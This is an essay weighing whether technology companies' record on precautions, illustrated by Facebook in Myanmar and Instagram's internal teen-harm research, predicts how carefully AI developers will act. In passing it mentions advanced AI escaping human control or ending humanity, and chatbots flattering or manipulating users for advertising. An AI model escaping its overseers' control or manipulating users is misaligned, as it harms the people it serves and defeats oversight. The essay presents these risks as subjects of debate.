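# What Silicon Valley's Record on Precautions Says About AI Risk

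## The argument from past technology failures, and the view it answers

People who make the track-record argument use technology companies' handling of past risks to predict how AI developers will handle theirs. They cite companies that, they say, had warning of a danger and a workable way to reduce it, but went ahead anyway. They conclude that engineers' good sense is not enough to keep AI safe.

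Some scientists warn that advanced AI could escape human control and even end the human species. Others reply that engineers make dangerous machines safe before putting them into use, and will do the same with AI. The track-record argument is an objection to this second view.

Both sides are talking about precautions. A precaution is a step that somebody takes before anyone has proven harm, giving up money, time or something else of value to make the harm less likely or less severe. Examples are a brake, a delayed launch and a second person in a test car. The definition includes the sacrifice because a step that requires none needs no argument. It includes the timing because a repair after an accident may be welcome but comes too late for the people in the accident.

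### Brakes, food processors and jet engines

The best-known version of this reassurance comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt in Popular Science from his 2018 book, Pinker discussed thought experiments in which an AI pursues a single goal and disregards everything else. An AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a set level, for example, floods a town. Pinker thinks these stories refute themselves, because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He argues that real technology develops in small steps, has to satisfy several requirements at once, and is tested before use and adjusted afterwards. In an email published the next year on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he wrote more bluntly that nobody builds a complex technology to accomplish one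 goal and lets all other consequences be damned, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

Pinker's fullest example is the car. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he observed that carmakers do not only aim to get people from A to B as fast as possible, but also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

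The catalytic converter supports Pinker's argument less than the brakes do. Brakes protect the person who buys the car, and nobody would buy a car without them, whereas a converter cleans exhaust that other people breathe. Dirty exhaust is an externality, a harm that a product does to people other than its maker and buyers. American carmakers put converters on most new cars only in the mid-1970s, when they had to meet federal emissions limits. Cars do have both devices, as Pinker says, but ordinary engineering sense explains the brakes much better than the converter. Pinker knows about this problem. When Russell brought up the fossil fuel industry later in the debate, Pinker replied that people like energy and that nobody has had to pay for the external damage.

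Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, when he spoke about AI safety at a press event in Paris. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He said of dangerous AI, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

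In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that only a fool would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people on board. Airliners became very safe, he said, through decades of fine-tuning. TIME's editors noted at this point that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths over the years."

The note does not contradict LeCun, who never claimed that early jets were safe, but it makes his comparison less reassuring. A technology can be refined through its accidents only if they are small enough for society to survive and clear enough for investigators to learn from. Aviation met both conditions because each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study.

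Russell answered both men with an example from Facebook. He recalled an online exchange in which LeCun had dismissed the risk by saying that only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether that meant something like optimizing click-through, the rate at which users click on what a site shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using click-through years earlier because it was the incorrect objective.

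This is Russell's own account, and both sides can use it. LeCun could fairly say that Facebook found a mistake and corrected it, which is how refinement works. Russell's point is that the company found it after deployment, having in effect tested the product on a good part of the world. Pinker conceded in the debate that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense, though he still thought the catastrophe stories were too far-fetched to count as ordinary engineering.

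### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the track-record argument runs as follows.

1. Technology companies have had warnings of serious harm, along with precautions they could afford.
2. They have often declined those precautions, or put them off until the harm was done.
3. The causes of that behavior, such as competition to launch first and harm that falls on outsiders, persist at AI developers.
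4. So nobody can assume that AI developers will take adequate care.

Steps 1 and 2 are historical claims that can be checked against documents. The word "often" needs some caution because disasters attract more attention than uneventful launches (a selection effect). Step 3 is a claim about causes, and the argument depends mostly on it. If Facebook's troubles came from something peculiar to Facebook, they are a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic.

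This modest conclusion removes the presumption that AI developers will behave well, but it doesn't presume that they are reckless. Evidence about a particular developer could still show that it takes enough care. The conclusion also concerns only developers' conduct, not whether advanced AI is dangerous. Scandals at social networks can't settle that question, because a careless company with a harmless product hurts nobody. Someone who shares Pinker's view of the catastrophe stories can therefore accept all four steps without fearing a catastrophe.

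If the danger is real, good conduct would not be enough either. Russell mentioned Intel's Pentium chip, whose arithmetic circuits still gave wrong answers after billions of test cases, and the Japanese nuclear industry, which did not lack sophistication or concern for safety but still had the Fukushima disaster. Both are failures of ability, whereas the track-record argument is about whether companies are willing to take precautions.

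Much of the disagreement is about which reference class to use, meaning the group of past cases from which someone predicts a new one. Pinker uses cars and kitchen appliances, LeCun uses jet engines, and their critics mostly use social networks. Both sides use bridges. Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges.

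Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They accept the standard but deny that AI companies meet it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. The first figure is a design target and the second is a guess, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such guesses may be nonsense. Still, an engineer who guessed that a bridge had a similar chance of failing would not be allowed to open it.

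### Three versions

The track-record argument has no single author. Three versions of it differ mainly in the cause given for past failures: a race, a business model, or the rewards for cutting corners.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, blame the harm done by social media on a race between companies. In "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk from March 2023, they called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, meaning recommendation systems, the software that chooses which content each user sees next. Engineers tuned these systems to raise engagement, the time and activity users give a product. They argue that nobody wanted the harm that followed, but no company could stop alone because all of them were competing for the same hours of attention. By the time people saw the damage, they say, politics, journalism and teenagers' social lives depended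 on the platforms too heavily for an easy repair.

"Second contact" is with AI that creates content instead of selecting it, and Harris and Raskin saw the race starting again at a higher speed. By their figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took two months. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models and to have to show that a system is safe, as makers of drugs and airplanes do, but they did not ask anyone to stop research. The same month, they took the idea to the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that "humanity lost" in its first contact with AI, which was through social media.

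In one sentence, the talk blames recommendation systems for addiction, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, and some of those charges are much easier to support than others. Harris says that the people at YouTube did not know where their recommendations would lead. If that is true, YouTube is a poor example for step 1, because a company cannot decline a precaution against a danger that nobody has pointed out. But Harris also says that people did point out problems with social media. Whether a given company acted in ignorance or despite warnings depends on when the warnings came.

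Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier look instead at how the companies make their money. In their 2024 essay *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, they name five features of social media that have harmed society and that they also find in AI.

| Feature | In social media | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies that live on ads put engagement first | Ads inside a chatbot's answers, which users may mistake for plain advice |
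| Surveillance | Advertisers pay for detailed knowledge of each user | Personal assistants that work best when they know everything about their user |
| Virality | Feeds favor what people click on and share, which is often outrage | Cheap, automatic production of falsehoods and fake personas |
| Lock-in | Users who leave lose their friends, posts and photos | Users who switch lose an assistant that has learned their habits |
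| Monopolization | Network effects leave a few dominant firms | Large investors and established tech firms gain control of AI start-ups |

Sanders and Schneier criticize who uses these features and for what purpose, but they don't call the features evil in themselves. They also criticize externalities, writing that the platforms have virtually no incentive to control harm to the wider public, including people who never use the platforms. Their remedies are therefore mostly legal, such as limits on advertising, disclosure rules and antitrust enforcement.

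This version fits some AI risks far better than others. Advertising gives a company a reason to let a chatbot flatter or manipulate its users, but no reason to build a system that escapes the company's control, which would also be bad for business.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "corner-cutting is often competitive" in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of the supplement. They are answering the hope, which the other two versions don't address, that the market will weed out reckless companies because recklessness goes with incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Yudkowsky and Soares point to flaws in a flight control system that, they write, managers knew about and downplayed. Both companies were, and still are, giants in competitive industries.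 Both were under pressure to get a high-performance product to market sooner and more cheaply than their rivals could.

These cases bear directly on Pinker's example of cars and LeCun's of jets, because they come from the same two industries, long after those industries had learned how to be safe. They are weaker evidence about competition. The survival of Volkswagen and Boeing shows that cutting corners did not ruin them, but not that it helped them, and the paper says only that it is "not obvious" the companies are less competitive for it. Aviation's general safety record remains LeCun's best evidence, despite the two crashes.

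Yudkowsky and Soares do not think greed explains everything, either, because engineers also fool themselves. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded fuel, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice went on to develop better precautions. Valier's case is a small example of the process of refinement LeCun describes, and of the harm that can come before the improvements.

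### "Move fast and break things"

Critics who sum up the attitude behind such failures usually quote an old Facebook motto, "Move fast and break things." Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, explained it in a letter to investors when Facebook filed to sell shares in 2012. The idea, according to the text that NBC Bay Area reprinted, was that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." Zuckerberg wrote that growing companies slow down because they come to fear mistakes more than lost opportunities. Fortune (2012) described posters with the motto all over the company's campus, along with others that read "Done is better than perfect."

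The "things" in "Move fast and break things" were originally software. Zuckerberg dropped the motto at a developer conference in April 2014 and replaced it with "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. The Associated Press reported that the audience laughed. His reason was still speed, since fixing all the bugs "was slowing us down." A company post from that day, Sukhar (2014), in *f8*, announced a two-year stability guarantee for the core products that outside developers relied on. The guarantee was about keeping those developers' apps working, not about effects on elections or teenagers.

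The motto is decent evidence of Facebook's attitude, since Zuckerberg did treat breakage as a healthy sign. But it is poor evidence about any particular harm, because it doesn't show that anyone warned Facebook about violence in a given country or that the company had the means to prevent it.

### What a case has to show

Only particular cases can do that, and four questions decide whether a case supports the argument:

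1. Who warned the company, and when?
2. What precaution was available, and at what cost?
3. What did the company do?
4. How well does the evidence establish the harm, and the company's part in it?

If a company had no warning, ignorance alone may explain why it didn't take a precaution. If the burden of the precaution would have outweighed the harm it prevented, refusing it may have been reasonable. Public anger at a company is a poor guide to what the company caused, so we need evidence of the harm as well as the negligence.

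We also have to ask the same questions about companies that took care. Waymo and Uber tested self-driving cars in the same years with very different results, and Microsoft, long notorious for insecure software, halted work on Windows in 2002 to look for flaws. A list of failures proves only that failures happen, and Pinker could respond by pointing to bridges that are still standing. Including successes lets us compare companies in the same industry and ask whether a law, angry customers, an earlier accident, or managers who listened made one of them more careful. The answer matters especially for step 3, because AI developers might also resist pressures that some companies have resisted.

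## Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a largely Muslim minority, out of the country. For most people online in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. People who knew the country had been warning the company since 2013 that users were spreading hatred of Muslims on its site. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had responded too slowly.

### From cheap SIM cards to the expulsion

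Myanmar came online suddenly. The generals who ruled it until 2011 had kept the population isolated, and in 2012 only 1.1 percent of people used the internet. In 2013 a quasi-civilian government opened the phone market to two foreign companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, usually with a smartphone. These figures come from *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), a Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow and the fullest account of what Facebook knew.

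Phone companies attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. The head of one company, Telenor Myanmar, told Reuters that the offer was entirely Telenor's idea. Rohingya refugees who later sued Facebook allege that it also made deals with phone companies to install the app on new phones.

Violence against the Rohingya predated these events. In June 2012, riots in Rakhine State killed at least 80 people, and that year's clashes displaced 140,000. In July 2014, a false rumor that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in the city of Mandalay. In late 2016, after Rohingya militants attacked border posts, the army assaulted about ten villages, and a UN official accused the government of seeking ethnic cleansing. Militants attacked police posts in August 2017, and the army responded with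 the campaign that emptied much of the region.

### The warnings

Reuters identified five warnings that reached the company before the end of 2015.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker studying at Stanford | Elliott Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy | Online hate speech and false reports during the 2012 conflict |
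| March to December 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher | Facebook officials, in calls and online messages | Hate speech, false rumors and fake accounts, with examples |
| After the July 2014 riots | Myanmar's government, through the consultant Chris Tun | Facebook, in meetings that Tun helped arrange | False news |
| March 2015 | Schissler | More than a dozen employees at headquarters | Facebook and anti-Muslim violence |
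| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar | About a dozen employees at headquarters, including the policy official Mia Garlick, and others by video | Misuse of Facebook amid tension between Buddhists and Muslims |

Facebook responded to some of this. It took down a page whose title called for genocide against Muslims after activists pointed it out. But Schrage referred Callan to an internet-access initiative and two other officials, and Callan said none of them could deal with the actual problem. The government had more trouble than the activists. It briefly blocked Facebook in 2014 after Tun at first failed to reach the company. Facebook then promised to act on emailed reports, but Tun found that the government had to translate the posts into English first.

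Much of this account relies on the memories of people who gave the warnings, though Reuters also saw emails and messages that support parts of it. Facebook did not dispute the main point. Garlick told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society" and others in Myanmar.

### Who could read Burmese

In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and later that year there were about four, in Dublin and Manila, for Myanmar's 7.3 million active users. Other reviewers in Manila handled posts from Myanmar without knowing Burmese.

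Reuters reports that Accenture, which ran the outsourced reviewing, added Burmese speakers slowly and moved the work to Kuala Lumpur, but doesn't say how many there were in 2016 or 2017, the years of the worst violence. By June 2018, about 60 people there were reviewing posts from 18 million active users. Facebook also had three full-time Burmese speakers in Dublin that April.

These reviewers mostly worked through posts that users had reported and did not search for hate speech themselves. For years the reporting tool was in English, although people could post in Burmese. Facebook later added a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators. Filing a report did not always help. One activist reported a photograph in a post that called the aid worker pictured a traitor to the nation. Facebook rejected the complaint, and after six weeks of further complaints an employee explained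 that the activist had reported the photo but not the comment above it.

Software could not fill the gap. Many phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local font that encodes Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard, so two posts could look the same on screen but be stored as different text. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that fonts made it hard for the company's systems to identify slurs. Facebook's translation tool, a separate system, translated a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

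Mark Zuckerberg said in an April 2018 interview that Facebook's systems had caught incendiary messages the previous September. Phandeeyar and five other local groups wrote to him, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologized.

### What ranking could do

More reviewers could have removed more posts, but critics also blame how Facebook chose what to show people. The Rohingya refugees made this argument in their lawsuit, and Judge Ryan Nelson gave an example of it in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court.

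Suppose somebody publishes two posts, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya plot against Buddhists. The story gets more likes, shares and angry comments, so software that ranks posts by engagement shows it to more people, some of whom also react. The person notices which post did well and writes more stories and fewer recipes. Ranking by engagement is enough to cause this, even if nobody at Facebook wants it. The plaintiffs added that people in Myanmar were unusually vulnerable because they had little experience in judging what they read online.

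There is good evidence that the posts existed. In August 2018, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school found more than 1,000 attacks on the Rohingya and other Muslims still on Facebook, some of them up to six years old. Any estimate of how much further ranking spread such posts is inferred from how the system worked in general. The judges had to take the plaintiffs' account as true at that stage of the case, and nobody tested it. Outsiders have not been able to measure the effect since. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that researchers spent months trying and gave up, mainly because the platforms release too little data.

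### Four investigations compared

People usually cite four bodies' findings on Facebook's role: those of Reuters, the United Nations Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, BSR and Amnesty International. The UN mission's August 2018 report was mainly about the army's crimes. BSR, a consultancy that Facebook hired, produced *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), and Amnesty International produced *The Social Atrocity* (2022).

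| Source | Method | Main finding on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations mission | Accounts of victims and witnesses, within a wider inquiry into crimes in Myanmar | A "useful instrument" for people spreading hate; the company's response was "slow and ineffective" |
| Reuters | Interviews with former reviewers and people who had warned Facebook, internal messages, a collection of posts | Facebook had warnings from 2013 and very few staff who read Burmese |
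| BSR | Assessment against UN principles on business and human rights, May to September 2018 | Before 2018 Facebook did too little to stop people using it to incite violence |
| Amnesty International | Interviews with Rohingya refugees and others, earlier investigations, leaked company documents | Facebook's own systems amplified the hatred, and the company owes the Rohingya a remedy |

All four agree that Facebook did too little before 2018, and they reached that view in different ways. Their agreement is some evidence that the view is right, even though BSR and Amnesty could both read the earlier UN work. BSR's agreement is in one way the most telling because Facebook paid for its assessment, though BSR kept editorial control.

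BSR and Amnesty disagree about how Facebook failed in Myanmar. BSR's commentary on its own work, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), described a minority of users trying to incite offline violence, which implies that the problem was misuse of the platform. Amnesty rejects that view, which Facebook had itself promoted. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), the company had for years presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that had moderated too little. If Amnesty is right that Facebook amplified hate, hiring more reviewers would have left the main cause in place. Some critics thought BSR had been too lenient with Facebook, its client. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and argued that news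 outlets had been wrong to treat it as a confession.

The UN mission was more cautious about linking Facebook posts to violence than people who quote it tend to be. It wrote that the extent to which the posts had led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined", and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures for Myanmar. According to Time, the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, when he spoke of social media's "determining role". Amnesty presented its own report as an answer to the mission's call for an examination, but on violence it argues only that the volume and scale of the posts created a significant risk, which doesn't establish how much of the violence they caused.

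### What Facebook changed

On the day the UN mission reported, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, including those of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It admitted again that it had been too slow, according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). CyberScoop reported that almost 12 million people had followed the banned pages and accounts. In November, Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" (Warofka, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, 2018). Facebook (2018) reported that it acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year. It also kept the data from the banned accounts for investigators.

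So the company could do a good deal once it decided to, but it is less clear how well the changes have lasted. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged hateful enough to justify restriction under international law. Within a month 132 had disappeared, though outsiders cannot tell whether Facebook or the people who posted them took them down. The group reported the other 100, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. Facebook removed a few more posts after appeals, which left 84 of the original 232, or 36 percent, still public.

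The researchers found these posts by searching, so the percentages do not describe Facebook in Myanmar as a whole. They also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count. But the group cites Facebook's own global data, in which proactive moderation fell sharply after Zuckerberg announced an approach called "more speech, fewer mistakes". A company can take a precaution after a disaster and relax it within a few years.

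### In court

The Rohingya plaintiffs asked Meta for at least $150 billion. A district court dismissed the suit because they filed it too late. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, choosing which posts to show people counts as publishing.

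All three judges thought those precedents had stretched the law too far. Two of them urged the full court to reconsider, and Judge Nelson, who wrote the ruling, agreed in a separate opinion that the court had read the statute too broadly. In June, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs had asked for a rehearing and that Meta opposed it.

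The Rohingya plaintiffs' complaint that Facebook took reports only in English might have had a better chance than the rest of the suit. In a 2025 case against Twitter, the same court had held that Section 230 does not always block claims about faulty reporting tools. But the plaintiffs mentioned the complaint only once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that they had forfeited it.

Claims outside the courts have not gone better. Amnesty International wrote in 2022 that Meta had provided no effective remedy to the refugees. At the time, donors had funded just 1.6 percent of the $70.5 million the UN said the refugees needed for education that year.

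In a separate case, which covered Myanmar's liability but not Meta's, the International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Reparations were still to be set (The Rio Times, *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide*, 2026). It was the first time the court had condemned a state for genocide (Agence France-Presse, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026).

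### The four questions

Named people warned Facebook repeatedly from November 2013, some of them in person to senior staff. They mostly described rumors and hatred that could set neighbors against each other, as in Mandalay. Nobody in Reuters' account predicted a military campaign on the scale of 2017, but the UN official's accusation in 2016 was a public sign that events might be heading that way.

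Facebook could have hired Burmese speakers and offered a reporting form in Burmese. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned around $850 to $1,000 a month, so a team of 60 would have earned at most about $720,000 a year, which Facebook made in profit roughly every 24 minutes in 2017. Accenture's fees and managers' pay would have added to the bill, but Facebook could still have easily afforded it. Changing how it ranked posts, or holding back growth until it could moderate them, would have cost Facebook far more, and would also have hurt some people who had only just gained access to news and to each other.

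Facebook removed some posts and pages and hired a handful of reviewers, but it took its main steps in 2018, too late to prevent the expulsion of the Rohingya.

The killings and the expulsion are beyond serious dispute, and Facebook's neglect is very well documented. The evidence that the neglect contributed to the violence is much weaker. The United Nations mission named the army as the main perpetrator and found a degree of coordination that only a single command could produce. Soldiers under orders did not need a Facebook post to persuade them. Min Aung Hlaing called the operations the "unfinished job" of solving a "long-standing" problem, and the state had been excluding the Rohingya from national life since the 1960s. The riots of 2012 broke out when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* recounts how, in the years that followed, calls for violence also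 spread through officers' speeches, Buddhist temples, YouTube and Bluetooth messages.

Yet the army itself put a lot of work into Facebook. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, covers 43 pages from the second half of 2017. Of these, 37 had no visible link to the military, and 30 of the 37 carried hate speech, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). The investigators tied the pages to the army partly through shared creators and administrators. The generals already had soldiers, so they presumably used Facebook to win the support of civilians. Civilians mattered because militias, monks and local politicians also took part in the abuses or assisted them.

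The army would probably have attacked the Rohingya even without Facebook. The platform probably made it easier to win public approval for the attack and to draw civilians into it, but nobody has shown how much easier. The Mandalay riots are a clearer example of violence that a platform might have prevented, because the crowd was acting on a rumor that had spread partly on Facebook. Those riots were far less deadly, however, killing two people.

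## Instagram and teenagers

Many of the warnings Facebook received about teenagers' mental health came from its own researchers, whereas the warnings about Myanmar came mostly from outsiders. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and renamed itself Meta in 2021. A whistleblower and several lawsuits have since made much of its internal research public. In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials, and in August it agreed to pay US states and territories up to about $18 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Scientists still disagree about whether social media has harmed the mental health of teenagers in general.

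### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began reporting on them that September. The Instagram research in the documents consisted mostly of surveys and interviews in which teenagers described how the app made them feel. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

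In *What did Mark Zuckerberg know and when did he know it?*, Ingram quotes other slides showing that teenagers, unprompted, blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. Among those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the Americans traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram.

Facebook replied that people were misreading the percentages. The slide about body image referred to one in three of the girls who already had body image problems. Of all the teenagers in the survey, about 1 percent had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

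Those corrections are fair but not very comforting. About 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram every day, so if the survey was representative, 1 percent of them would be 220,000 people. The answers, whether favorable to Instagram or not, also can't establish what it caused, because a girl cannot know how she would have felt without it.

Facebook had also tested a possible remedy. Teenagers had told its researchers that the number of likes under each post made them anxious, so the company hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy. In 2020 employees told Mark Zuckerberg that they had seen no change in overall well-being. In 2021 Facebook began letting everyone hide the counts but left them visible by default. So the company did look for precautions, but an obvious one may not have done much good.

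### The study that Meta stopped

Researchers can learn more by asking some people to stop using a product and comparing them with others who keep using it. Meta began such a study, called Project Mercury, in 2020, according to After Babel, the newsletter of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, one of the company's best-known critics. Meta and the people suing it disagree about what happened to the study.

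Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes court filings that became public in November 2025. In them, the plaintiffs quoted internal documents about a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher allegedly objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison." Another employee worried that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

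Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. It was flawed, because people who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But academic experiments have the same problem, and researchers publish them with a caveat. Meta could have done that or designed a better study. The states' trial ended in a settlement after little more than a week, so the jury never decided which account of Meta's motives was right.

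Other former employees have made similar accusations. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years, is one of the whistleblowers who claimed that Meta had erased data on the grooming and sexual harm of children in virtual reality. Meta answered that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn told senators that this answer was "dishonest, at best" (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). When Meta was accused earlier of cutting funding for work on users' well-being, it replied that it had increased the funding and built more than 30 tools for teenagers and families (Carrier Management, 2023).

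Some of the most quoted evidence comes from staff chats. A Meta researcher allegedly wrote to a colleague that "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers" (The Markup, *'We're basically pushers'*, 2026). Plaintiffs chose these lines, and POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* noted that many of the documents were still under seal and others were available only as snippets of longer conversations. A joke between colleagues proves little about a company's policy, but it does suggest that some employees who studied the product were uneasy about it.

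### Plans to discredit a critic

More documents became public in October 2026. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Meta had included lawyers in sensitive discussions and then claimed attorney-client privilege over them, but that the judge rejected the claim for these documents. Cailin O'Connor is a professor who studies how industries influence science, and a critic of Meta.

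Some of the papers concern Haidt. Meta employees discussed a "whisper strategy" against him at meetings on 7 and 8 March 2023, a year before he published his bestseller *The Anxious Generation*, according to *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten* (De Bruyckere, 2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. One goal was to "get the academic community to disavow" him, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. An executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write a "take-down piece".

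It is much less clear that Meta carried out the plan. Gelman says nobody at the company contacted him about Haidt. The psychologist Candice Odgers, probably Haidt's most prominent academic critic, says Meta never approached her to influence what she said in public. Heer found no direct reference to her in the unsealed notes (*Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, 2026). The researcher danah boyd, another critic of Haidt, complains in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026) that scholars who knew nothing of the plan now have to defend their sincerity.

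Other parts of the same release are more relevant to precautions. According to O'Connor, Meta's lawyers were stopping internal researchers from studying teenagers' mental health, and the researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only positive outcomes. Employees also planned to propose a study to the US National Academies of Sciences and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions" in it. If that failed, they would work with another group and keep evaluations of Meta's product features out of the study. A company that avoids learning whether its product is harmful cannot later use its ignorance as an excuse. However, these plans do not prove that Meta influenced anything the Academies later published.

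### Safety tools that few people used

The trial of the states' case opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. One of the main witnesses was Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later returned as a consultant on Instagram. In October 2021 he had emailed Zuckerberg and other executives the results of an internal survey, in which about one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. He testified that young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly acknowledged (OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026)).

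Survey answers are weak evidence about whether Instagram causes depression, because a teenager would have to work out what her life would be like if Instagram did not exist. They are much better evidence about sexual advances, since a 14-year-old can report whether a stranger propositioned her last week.

The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public even though few teenagers used it. In another internal document that the jury saw, Meta employees wrote that constraints meant to "minimize harm to the ecosystem" had led to a strategy of relying on tools that users had to switch on themselves. They called the strategy "ineffective" (MLex (2026)). Mosseri defended the company's progress on safety. In 2024 Meta had introduced Teen Accounts, which apply protections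 to teenagers automatically.

Whether a safety tool is optional or automatic matters because most people never change their settings. A company can build an optional tool, advertise it and lose very little engagement if hardly anyone turns it on.

Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported in May 2025, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire about a change and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing risks and the requirements for launch. Until then, human reviewers had to approve such changes. NPR saw internal documents in which Meta considered extending automation to sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

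Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. If so, reviewers could spend more time on hard cases. But under this plan, identifying those cases depends heavily on how the team that wants to launch a feature describes it. Although nobody has tied a particular harm to the change, it is evidence about Meta's priorities, since the company was speeding up its checks while thousands of plaintiffs were accusing it of checking too little.

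### Getting around Section 230

The plaintiffs had to overcome Section 230, the same law on publishing users' posts that had defeated the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit. Under this law, if a user libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. Congress passed the law partly so that websites could remove some bad posts without becoming liable for all the posts they missed.

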